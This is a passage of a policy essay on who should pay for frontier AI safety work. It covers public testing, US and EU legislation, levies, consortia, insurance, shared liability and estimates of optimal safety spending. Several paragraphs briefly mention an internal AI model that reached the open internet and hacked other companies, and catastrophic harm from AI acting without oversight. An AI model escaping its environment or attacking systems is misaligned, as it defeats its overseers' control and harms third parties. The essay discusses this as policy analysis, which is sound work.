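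The argument supports spending more on the science of testing, but it is a poor argument against government testers, because private evaluators cannot apply tests that do not exist either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty about OpenAI's proposed federal framework, in which dangerous-capability tests, outside audits and conditions on government purchases all depend on methods that nobody has developed. Someone has to fund these methods before anyone can use them, and because they are a public good, the state has a stronger reason to fund their development than to carry out every test.

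Some legislators want to make government testing compulsory. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit systems above a set threshold of computing power to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would solve the problem of access and use the department's weapons expertise. But testing before a sale would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, so a public testing programme would also have to examine models during development, perhaps with the resident staff that the Institute for Progress recommends.

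### Requirements that companies pay to meet

A government can set requirements without doing the safety work or paying for it, and the European Union's AI Act comes closest to this. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developers pay for this work, and they also supply much of the detail because, under a voluntary code of practice, each company writes its own safety framework and defines the level of risk it will accept. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, examining a model itself and ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

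American state laws do less to set a standard. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. Illinois' SB 315 also puts its obligations on developers. A developer could meet a publication requirement with a weak framework, though outsiders could then criticise it. The Institute for Progress says neither the California nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

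Two California bills would give outside bodies a larger role. SB 813, in its original 2025 version, would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers that applied to them. Certified developers would have had a defence in injury lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but weakened the threat of damages on which Weil's proposal relies. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. This might make their reports more trustworthy, but the bill sets no standard for AI models and would not oblige developers to do more safety work.

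The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 after splitting up their earlier draft. It sorts developers into three tiers. All of them would have to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours according to the Institute for Progress. Larger developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an independent audit every year and regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally. The very largest would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

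Anthropic has shared a rival draft with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes similar requirements for testing, safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluation, but the two proposals differ on who could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce, not the president or any other official, could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge. Going to court would be slower in an emergency but would protect a company from an official who disliked its politics, a danger Anthropic has reason to take seriously after its dispute with the Defense Department.

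| Law or bill | Who decides what is good enough | Who pays for the safety work | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers propose; the European Commission can reject their approach | Developers | Demand information, examine models, impose fines, withdraw a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly developers, in frameworks they must publish | Developers | Impose fines |
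| California's SB 813 (2025 version) | Private bodies that the state designates | Developers that seek certification | Choose the certifying bodies |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 version) | Nobody; the bill covers only auditors' conduct | Whoever commissions an audit | Require auditors to register |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Developers write frameworks; licensed bodies review the largest companies | Developers | Impose penalties, suspend a model in an emergency |
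| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers write plans; registered evaluators review them | Developers | Ask a judge to halt a model |

In most of these schemes, the company still makes the first decision about how much safety is enough, and the law requires it to publish that decision or show it to someone else. This uses the developer's knowledge of its own systems, but an inadequate plan can stand if evaluators have the authority to check only whether the company followed it.

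Fines have to be very large to influence companies this size. The RAISE Act's highest penalty, $3 million for a repeat violation, is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every hour and a half in the first half of 2026. The June draft of the federal bill allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could have cost $365 million, or about a week of Anthropic's spending. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. Even that may be less than a developer would lose by delaying an important model, so the power to stop a release is likely to matter more than the fine.

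The emergency powers would apply only to extreme cases. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action by an AI system without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft uses the same two figures. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. To suspend a model after something like the attack on Hugging Face, officials would have to show that much worse was likely to follow. The high threshold guards against abuse of the power, but it leaves audits and fines as the only way to deal with ordinary safety failures.

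### Who benefits from the rules

People reasonably wonder whether frontier developers ask for regulation in order to burden their rivals. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accuses the leading developers of wanting the government to eliminate competition from models whose weights anyone can download.

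Anthropic's draft does not fit the simplest version of this suspicion, because it would spare small competitors. It would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But it would also override some state laws that bind Anthropic. The draft also shows how capture could happen less deliberately. If officials depend on developers for model access, technical knowledge and even legislative language, they may come to see the problem as developers do. Public funding for independent research would reduce that dependence. Placing government staff inside the companies would give officials better information but might bring their outlook closer to the industry's.

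Federal rules could also weaken protections that already exist. The June draft would have barred American states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought this provision made it harmful overall. More than 200 state legislators, split almost equally between the parties, asked Congress to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

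The FRONTIER Act narrowed the provision so that it would displace only state laws on transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this would still displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Transformer reports that the state laws would lose their force before the federal system was ready. A single national standard makes sense for models that people use everywhere, and legislators can create one without such a gap by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further.

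### Congress after the November elections

Legislation may be too slow to keep up with AI developers. Eleven bills from the original package passed the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Congress could write broad goals into law and let an agency update the technical requirements. This would be faster, but it would give officials more discretion, a serious drawback for anyone worried about political control of CAISSI.

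Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it. If every Democrat supported a bill, four Republican senators would be enough to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks this would be hard at present without weakening the bill until it was no longer very useful.

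Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, but their sponsors can reintroduce them. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and leaves states free to adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

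Narrower proposals may have a better chance of passing. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan cooperation, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

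Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISSI into a bill that the president cannot easily veto, such as one that funds the government or the military. The United States may therefore pay for more government testing before it requires any developer to take part. More funding would let CAISSI hire experts and develop better tests, but developers could still decide which models to submit. Until Congress sets requirements, they will probably come mainly from American states, and Wiblin wants California to adopt stronger ones as a stopgap.

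### Rules that stop at the border

A national law binds every developer in the country but not their foreign rivals. The Institute for Progress warns that enforcing limits only at home could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. A government that fears falling behind may relax its requirements. The institute recommends using the existing dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines while developing the verification technology that a reliable agreement would need.

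Governments, unlike companies and customers, can slow a foreign rival by controlling exports. Transformer reports that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If his account is accurate, export controls could give the United States time to make its own developers more careful without losing its lead.

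The advantage depends on consistent enforcement. A White House official believes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips that it obtained through smuggling or used remotely in Thailand. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. The same department houses CAISSI and, under the FRONTIER Act, would be able to suspend dangerous models.

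## The case for a pooled fund

Supporters of a pooled fund want developers to pay for safety work without choosing what their own contributions fund. Taxpayers would not bear the cost, and a fund with its own income would depend less on the politicians who set CAISSI's budget. Each developer would also know that its rivals were contributing.

A pooled fund can take four main forms. A levy and a research consortium collect money to spend on safety work. Compulsory insurance and shared liability collect money to compensate victims, which is expected to lead companies to do more safety work to reduce what they pay.

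| Design | Who pays | Who decides | What happens if a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Every developer above a legal threshold | An independent body | It faces fines or loses permission to release models |
| Research consortium | The members, sometimes with public money | The members' board | It stays outside and gets the results late or not at all |
| Compulsory insurance | The insured developers, through premiums | The insurer, which sets conditions for cover | It cannot legally operate |
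| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers, after a catastrophe that one of them cannot pay for | Courts decide what is owed; developers decide how to prevent harm | It owes a debt that a court can enforce |

### A levy spent by an independent body

A levy is meant to remove a conflict of interest that recent legislation has left in place. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators. Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind both laws, points out that this can be a conflict of interest, since an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.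 If a fund pays the fee and somebody else chooses the evaluator, the evaluator doesn't risk losing work by writing a harsh report. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that such changes make reports more honest.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends that governments either fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. It lists a "common industry fund" among the possible safeguards. The rules would cover developers that exceed the revenue or research-spending thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill and whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator and give it an unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review and say where it disagreed with the developer.

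Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high, to stop developers from looking for the most generous evaluator. How evaluators are assigned matters as much as where the money comes from, because a developer that could choose its evaluator could reward leniency with repeat business even if every payment came from a common fund.

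Anthropic does not propose a rate for the contributions or a body to hold them. It recommends penalties for developers that skip an evaluation or use an unsuitable evaluator, so a law would also need to make contributing compulsory. The contributions need not be large. If five developers each had sales of $50 billion, a levy of 0.2% would raise $500 million a year, more than five times AISI's budget. A levy on sales would raise little from a company that trains dangerous models before it has many customers, so legislators might also want a levy on research spending.

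Others have proposed institutions that could run such a scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body that would fund and accredit evaluators. Another possible model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation supervised by a federal agency. Brokerage firms must join it and pay for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, suggests that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar for frontier AI.

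Whoever runs a single fund would have great power over which evaluators survive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports embedded evaluators but has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, AFP reports. A fund would also not remove personal ties between evaluators and developers. David Sacks questions METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR takes no money from AI companies.

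The closest precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American reactor operators set up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the accident made operators realise they shared a reputation and would have to police one another. INPO inspects plants, does research, collects good practices and gives each operator a report card. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but an operator that left would lose its cover from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures only INPO members. INPO's inspections also affect the premiums. In one case INPO brought down a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the federal regulator.

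Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation that substantially improved safety across the industry. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers whom Trout cites think self-regulation lasted partly because the government might have stepped in if it failed. INPO is also less independent than the bodies proposed for AI, since the operators run it together. Most of them had local monopolies when they founded it and could help one another without losing customers, whereas frontier developers would be helping direct competitors.

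### A research consortium

Fierce competitors have paid for research together before. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers that were losing business to Japanese companies founded SEMATECH to improve manufacturing methods. The members paid dues based on their sales, and the US government added about $100 million a year until the mid-1990s. Members controlled the research programme and could leave, as some did in the early 1990s.

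In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. Members' total spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fallen if it saved them from paying separately for the same research. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH cut its members' research spending by about $300 million a year.

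A consortium can succeed even if spending falls. Suppose the method for detecting deception in the earlier example, which costs 100, is worth 120 to each of the five developers instead of 40. If they keep their research secret, all five may develop it, at a total cost of 500. A consortium could develop it once for 100, and everyone would be just as safe. At the original value of 40, a consortium would instead raise spending from nothing to 100.

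The estimate suggests that SEMATECH mostly eliminated duplicate work. This weakens the case for its public subsidy, because the savings gave members a reason to fund it themselves. But the members included most of the largest American chipmakers, so companies outside SEMATECH may be a poor guide to what members would have spent without it. If members controlled the agenda of an AI consortium, they would probably put methods that made their products more reliable ahead of work that mainly protects the public.

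### Compulsory insurance

A developer that has to buy insurance pays for its risk in advance, and the insurer can demand safety work as a condition of cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that the effect depends heavily on how the law is worded. If many AI companies had to carry about $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest developers would in effect insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

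Trout would instead require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes such as biological weapons attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need cover of around $2 billion or more from a financially strong insurer that was not its own subsidiary. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay $2 billion without insurance, so the main benefit would be having an outside institution that loses money if it misjudges the developer's precautions.

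Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide so much cover. After talking to them, Trout expects a few might cover several hundred million dollars for a premium of 6–10% of the sum insured, compared with 0.5% or less for a typical cyber policy. If a developer could get $2 billion of cover at 8%, it would pay $160 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every three days in the first half of 2026.

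Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers would elect its board, lend it engineers and get back any surplus, so they would gain from preventing accidents cheaply. If they failed to set one up, the government could make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, which shares a risk that none of them wants to cover alone. This would cost developers more than a mutual, so the threat of it might persuade them to cooperate.

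Nuclear insurers in the United States have a long but mixed record with rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association, employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adds surcharges for poor safety. A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years, and a later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Yet the Three Mile Island accident happened while the association was covering operators' liability.

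Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not foreseen. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover per dollar insured at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout accepts that company-specific AI risks will be hard to price, but argues that an insurer can still charge more for larger operations and refuse to cover companies without basic protections. A mandate could also require the insurer to search for new threats.

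Insurers have also created safety standards. William Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who were losing money to faulty electrical equipment. The laboratory wrote standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers put its mark on those that passed, and the mark became common on American electrical goods. As the laboratory grew, manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' money, and in 2024 its testing business became a listed company. The laboratory had come to depend on the companies whose products it tested, and a pooled fund for AI would need rules to prevent the same dependence.

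### Liability for one another's catastrophes

Insurance of $2 billion would cover very little of a disaster that cost trillions. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, also by Friedman, takes the idea from the associations through which American insurers cover an insolvent competitor's obligations. Riskier developers would owe larger shares, under a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue. Developers would be free to decide how to reduce the danger.

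In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 trillion refused to spend $10 billion on halving a 1% risk of $5 trillion of harm, because this would have saved it only $5 billion. Suppose four other developers, each also worth $1 trillion, had to share the remaining $4 trillion of damages equally. Halving the risk would then save each of them $5 billion. If each contributed $1.25 billion towards the precaution and the first developer paid the remaining $5 billion, each of the four would still be $3.75 billion better off.

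The careless developer's own incentive has not changed, because it still loses at most $1 trillion. Any improvement has to come from its rivals, who must be able to see the danger and agree on what to do. The arrangement also assumes that the rivals could pay. A $5 trillion AI disaster would probably destroy much of the value of every AI company, leaving less money for victims than the companies' earlier valuations suggested.

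A company might take more risks if it expected rivals to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can before the others owe anything. He worries that this could bankrupt a company close to a major safety breakthrough, or let less scrupulous owners acquire its technology. In such cases, the law could make the others pay sooner and treat their payments as loans to the developer. But a developer that expected this exception would have less reason to be careful, and any leading developer could claim that its research was too important to lose.

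American reactor operators have had a similar obligation since 1975, when Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act, the law on compensation for nuclear accidents. An operator's own insurance, currently $500 million for a large site, covers claims first. If claims exceed that, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, paid in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, these payments would provide roughly $15 billion. No accident has ever required them. The claims from Three Mile Island came to about $70 million, which insurers paid.

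The shared layer therefore shows that competing companies will accept responsibility for one another's accidents, but nobody has tested whether they would pay promptly. It also doesn't seem to have made operators watch one another. Trout notes that they did not create a mutual or an effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. This is weak evidence, because only four years passed between the amendment and the accident, but it suggests that a bill that may never come gets less attention than a yearly premium. The nuclear obligation is also much milder than Friedman's proposal, because the law caps each operator's payment and charges the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one.

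### Free riders, newcomers and competition law

The AI industry already has a small voluntary pool, the AI Safety Fund, which was created in late 2023 to pay for outside research and evaluation. It has received just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. CAISSI receives about that much in a year. The Meridian Institute, the fund's first manager, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. Companies that can use published research for free have little reason to give more, so a large pool would almost certainly have to be compulsory.

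Even a compulsory levy would not reach foreign developers, who could still use the published results. That would make their models safer too, but the companies that pay the levy would complain and would have a reason to ask for the results to be kept secret. A developer could also pay the levy and cut its own safety budget by the same amount. The pool would then change who controlled the money without funding any more work.

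Large contributions could also keep new companies out of the market. A $160 million insurance premium would be about 0.3% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but 32% for one that had just reached $500 million, the threshold in Anthropic's framework. A levy based on sales avoids this problem, and insurance requirements could increase gradually with a company's activity, as Trout suggests for smaller developers. The ban on captives would also help, because if the largest developers could insure themselves, the others might have nobody to share a mutual with.

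Competition law is a more manageable obstacle. American law has treated registered joint research more leniently since 1984, which made a consortium such as SEMATECH less risky for its members. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow. Sharing test methods or accident reports does little harm to customers, but an agreement to delay new models could raise prices and protect the leading companies. If developers believe that safety requires such a delay, an official outside the industry should have to approve it.

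### When members protect one another

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to improve one another's behaviour, but also to hide one another's failures. The nuclear industry did both. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that they abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid further publicity. INPO's ratings of individual plants are also normally private.

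Shared liability would strengthen the incentive to stay silent. If a court held one developer responsible for a catastrophe, its rivals would have to pay part of the damages, so they would have good reason to share lawyers and expert witnesses with the defence. An engineer who revealed evidence of another company's negligence would expose their own employer to a large bill. Friedman is probably right that developers would put more pressure on a careless rival before an accident, but afterwards they would side with it.

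Insurers can also help to conceal evidence. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damning information about their clients' failures. Under negligence law, a single insurer for the whole AI industry might oppose better safety methods, because if one developer adopted a better method, courts could more easily find the others negligent for lacking it. Such an insurer would want every developer to meet the existing standard but would have less interest in raising it. Strict liability would largely remove this problem, since competitors' practices would no longer affect a developer's liability.

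It would also help if the pooled body did not keep safety problems secret for the developers that fund it. It could be required to publish its evaluations and report serious incidents to the government, and people with no financial interest in the developers could hold a majority on its board. Having evaluators publish their own reviews, as Anthropic proposes, would work better for this than INPO's confidential ratings.

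### Research that insurers would not fund

Insurers sometimes pay for research. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal government did. But competition discourages this, because rivals can offer lower premiums to the companies an insurer has made safer. A single mutual insurer would avoid this problem because it would insure all the developers that benefited from its research. Trout also expects it to invest more because its members would not want one company's accident to turn the public against the whole industry.

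The limit on cover is harder to overcome. An insurer whose cover is capped at $2 billion loses the same amount whether a catastrophe does $2 billion of damage or $5 trillion. Halving a 1% risk would reduce its expected claims by only $10 million, or $50 million if the same method protected five developers. Those savings could pay for inspections and better security, but not for the $10 billion precaution in the earlier example. Research into systems that are still years away would be even less attractive to the insurer, because it might not prevent any claims while the current policies were in force.

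A mutual's members could vote to spend more than this, but they could also vote to return the money to themselves. A levy is better here because its managers would not have to recover the cost through lower claims, and the law could reserve part of the money for research with no immediate commercial use. The managers could not judge whether that research was worth paying for by looking at profits or a fall in claims, so they would need some other way to do it.

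## How much safety work is missing?

A government, a group of customers or the managers of a pooled fund would have to decide how much safety work to buy. If developers already do nearly enough, nobody else needs to pay. Some economists have tried to calculate how much spending would be worthwhile, and other researchers have measured how much effort goes into safety now. The difference between the two should be the shortfall, but both estimates are very uncertain.

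### What a lower risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats the chance that AI kills everyone like any other risk of death. Jones starts with the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly that figure to judge safety rules.

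At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

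But $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk, and money might remove only part of it. In Jones's model, a country that spends a share s of its GDP every year for T years lowers the risk of extinction to

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(Ts)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

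| Assumption | Best annual spending, according to Jones |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP |
| The initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a tenth of the removable risk | Nothing |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

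These shares look too high by the paper's own figures. Jones puts the value of removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count one year of spending instead of ten.

Counting the cost of all ten years reduces optimal spending in the baseline case to zero. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth at most $25,000 to each person, while average consumption is $56,000 a year. Spending less buys slightly more risk reduction per dollar but still costs more than it is worth. However, Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, optimal spending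 in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP.

The model is therefore more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for calculating it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

Another billion dollars is easier to justify than several per cent of GDP. At $10 million per life, $1 billion is worth spending if it prevents 100 expected deaths, which in a country of 340 million people means lowering the risk of extinction by one in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline case, a billion dollars would lower it by only about one in eight million. But his formula assumes that each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, whereas funders can start with the most promising projects. The first few billion dollars could easily be several times as effective per dollar as a programme that costs trillions.

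*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. It calls the present underinvestment "colossal". The calculation compares a risky future with one in which success is certain. Nobody can guarantee success, so the 10% indicates how much is at stake rather than how much safety research is worth buying.

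### The call for one third

In October 2023, before most of these calculations existed, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much simpler target, calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety at the time. Insurance Journal reported that the signatories included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

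The researchers chose a third because it would be comparable to spending on capabilities. They did not derive it from an estimate of risk or of what the money would achieve. They also defined the work broadly, to include making systems reliable in new situations, making them reflect the values of different populations and defending against attacks that use AI. A developer could therefore count some ordinary product development towards the target.

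Three years later, the best published figure from a developer is less than a fifth of the target. Anthropic devoted roughly 6% of its research compute to safety in a sample week, though the target applies to budgets, which also include salaries. OpenAI made a smaller promise in 2023. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems far more capable than people (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A fixed pledge like this becomes a smaller share of a company's compute as the company grows. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

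More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that developers reserve minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international meeting in May, is intended to encourage enough public and private investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. These proposals keep the idea behind the one-third call, but no developer is required to meet that figure.

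### What the measurements count

Estimates of the share of AI research that goes into safety range from below 1% to about 12%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort almost 56,000 papers by subject from their titles and abstracts, covering every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI and counts research on reliability as well as safety. For earlier years, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports an estimate from Georgetown University.

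| What was measured | Period | Safety's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at three leading conferences | 2019 | 0.3% | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
| Papers at two of the same conferences | 2026 | 8.3% | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
| AI papers of all kinds | 2017–2022 | About 2% | DailyAI |
| Papers on generative AI, with reliability counted as safety | January 2020 to March 2025 | About 12.5% | Strauss and colleagues |
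| Anthropic's AI research compute | One week in July 2026 | About 6% | Soni |
| The part of that research carried out by AI | The same week | About 12% | Soni |

Much of the disagreement comes from work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as training it to follow instructions. The conference count includes alignment training as safety research, and it is the second-largest subject there. Anthropic counts work as capability research if it serves both purposes equally. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would classify as capability research anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The same project could therefore raise safety's share of papers while lowering its share of compute.

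The share of research that goes to safety depends on what a company counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen's proposal describes an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for filters against misuse, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the other research is all safety work, safety gets about 6% of research compute. If a tenth of the capability research also makes models safer and the company counts it as safety work, the share rises to about 15% without any change in the research itself.

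Publications are a poor guide to how much a company spends on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classifies by title 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. According to the post, the fall may only reflect Anthropic starting to publish more about its products. A blog post also takes far less work than most research papers, and developers keep some safety work secret.

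The conference figures are more useful for showing which subjects researchers neglect. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 55 are about tests for dangerous capabilities, nine about control (ways to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it) and three about biological risks. Much research of this kind appears outside conferences, and some would be dangerous to publish, so the true gaps are probably smaller. Still, the total number of papers can rise while too few cover rare catastrophes, which developers have the least commercial reason to study.

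### Whether the field can use more money

A sceptic could accept that AI is dangerous and still think more money would achieve little. Capabilities improve when developers train larger models with more compute, but Bengio and colleagues say this will not solve the main problems in safety. Some of these problems may need conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody knows whether researchers will make them in time. If there are no good methods to develop, funders will pay for weak projects. The zero-spending cases in Jones's model are a numerical version of this objection.

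Skilled people are also scarce, as METR found when it struggled to hire researchers despite having plenty of money. Suppose a field employs 100 researchers at $500,000 each, and its funders double the $50 million budget. If they can find only ten more qualified people, average pay could rise to about $909,000 while the amount of work rises by just 10%. If those ten people came from other safety organisations, the total amount of safety work would not rise at all.

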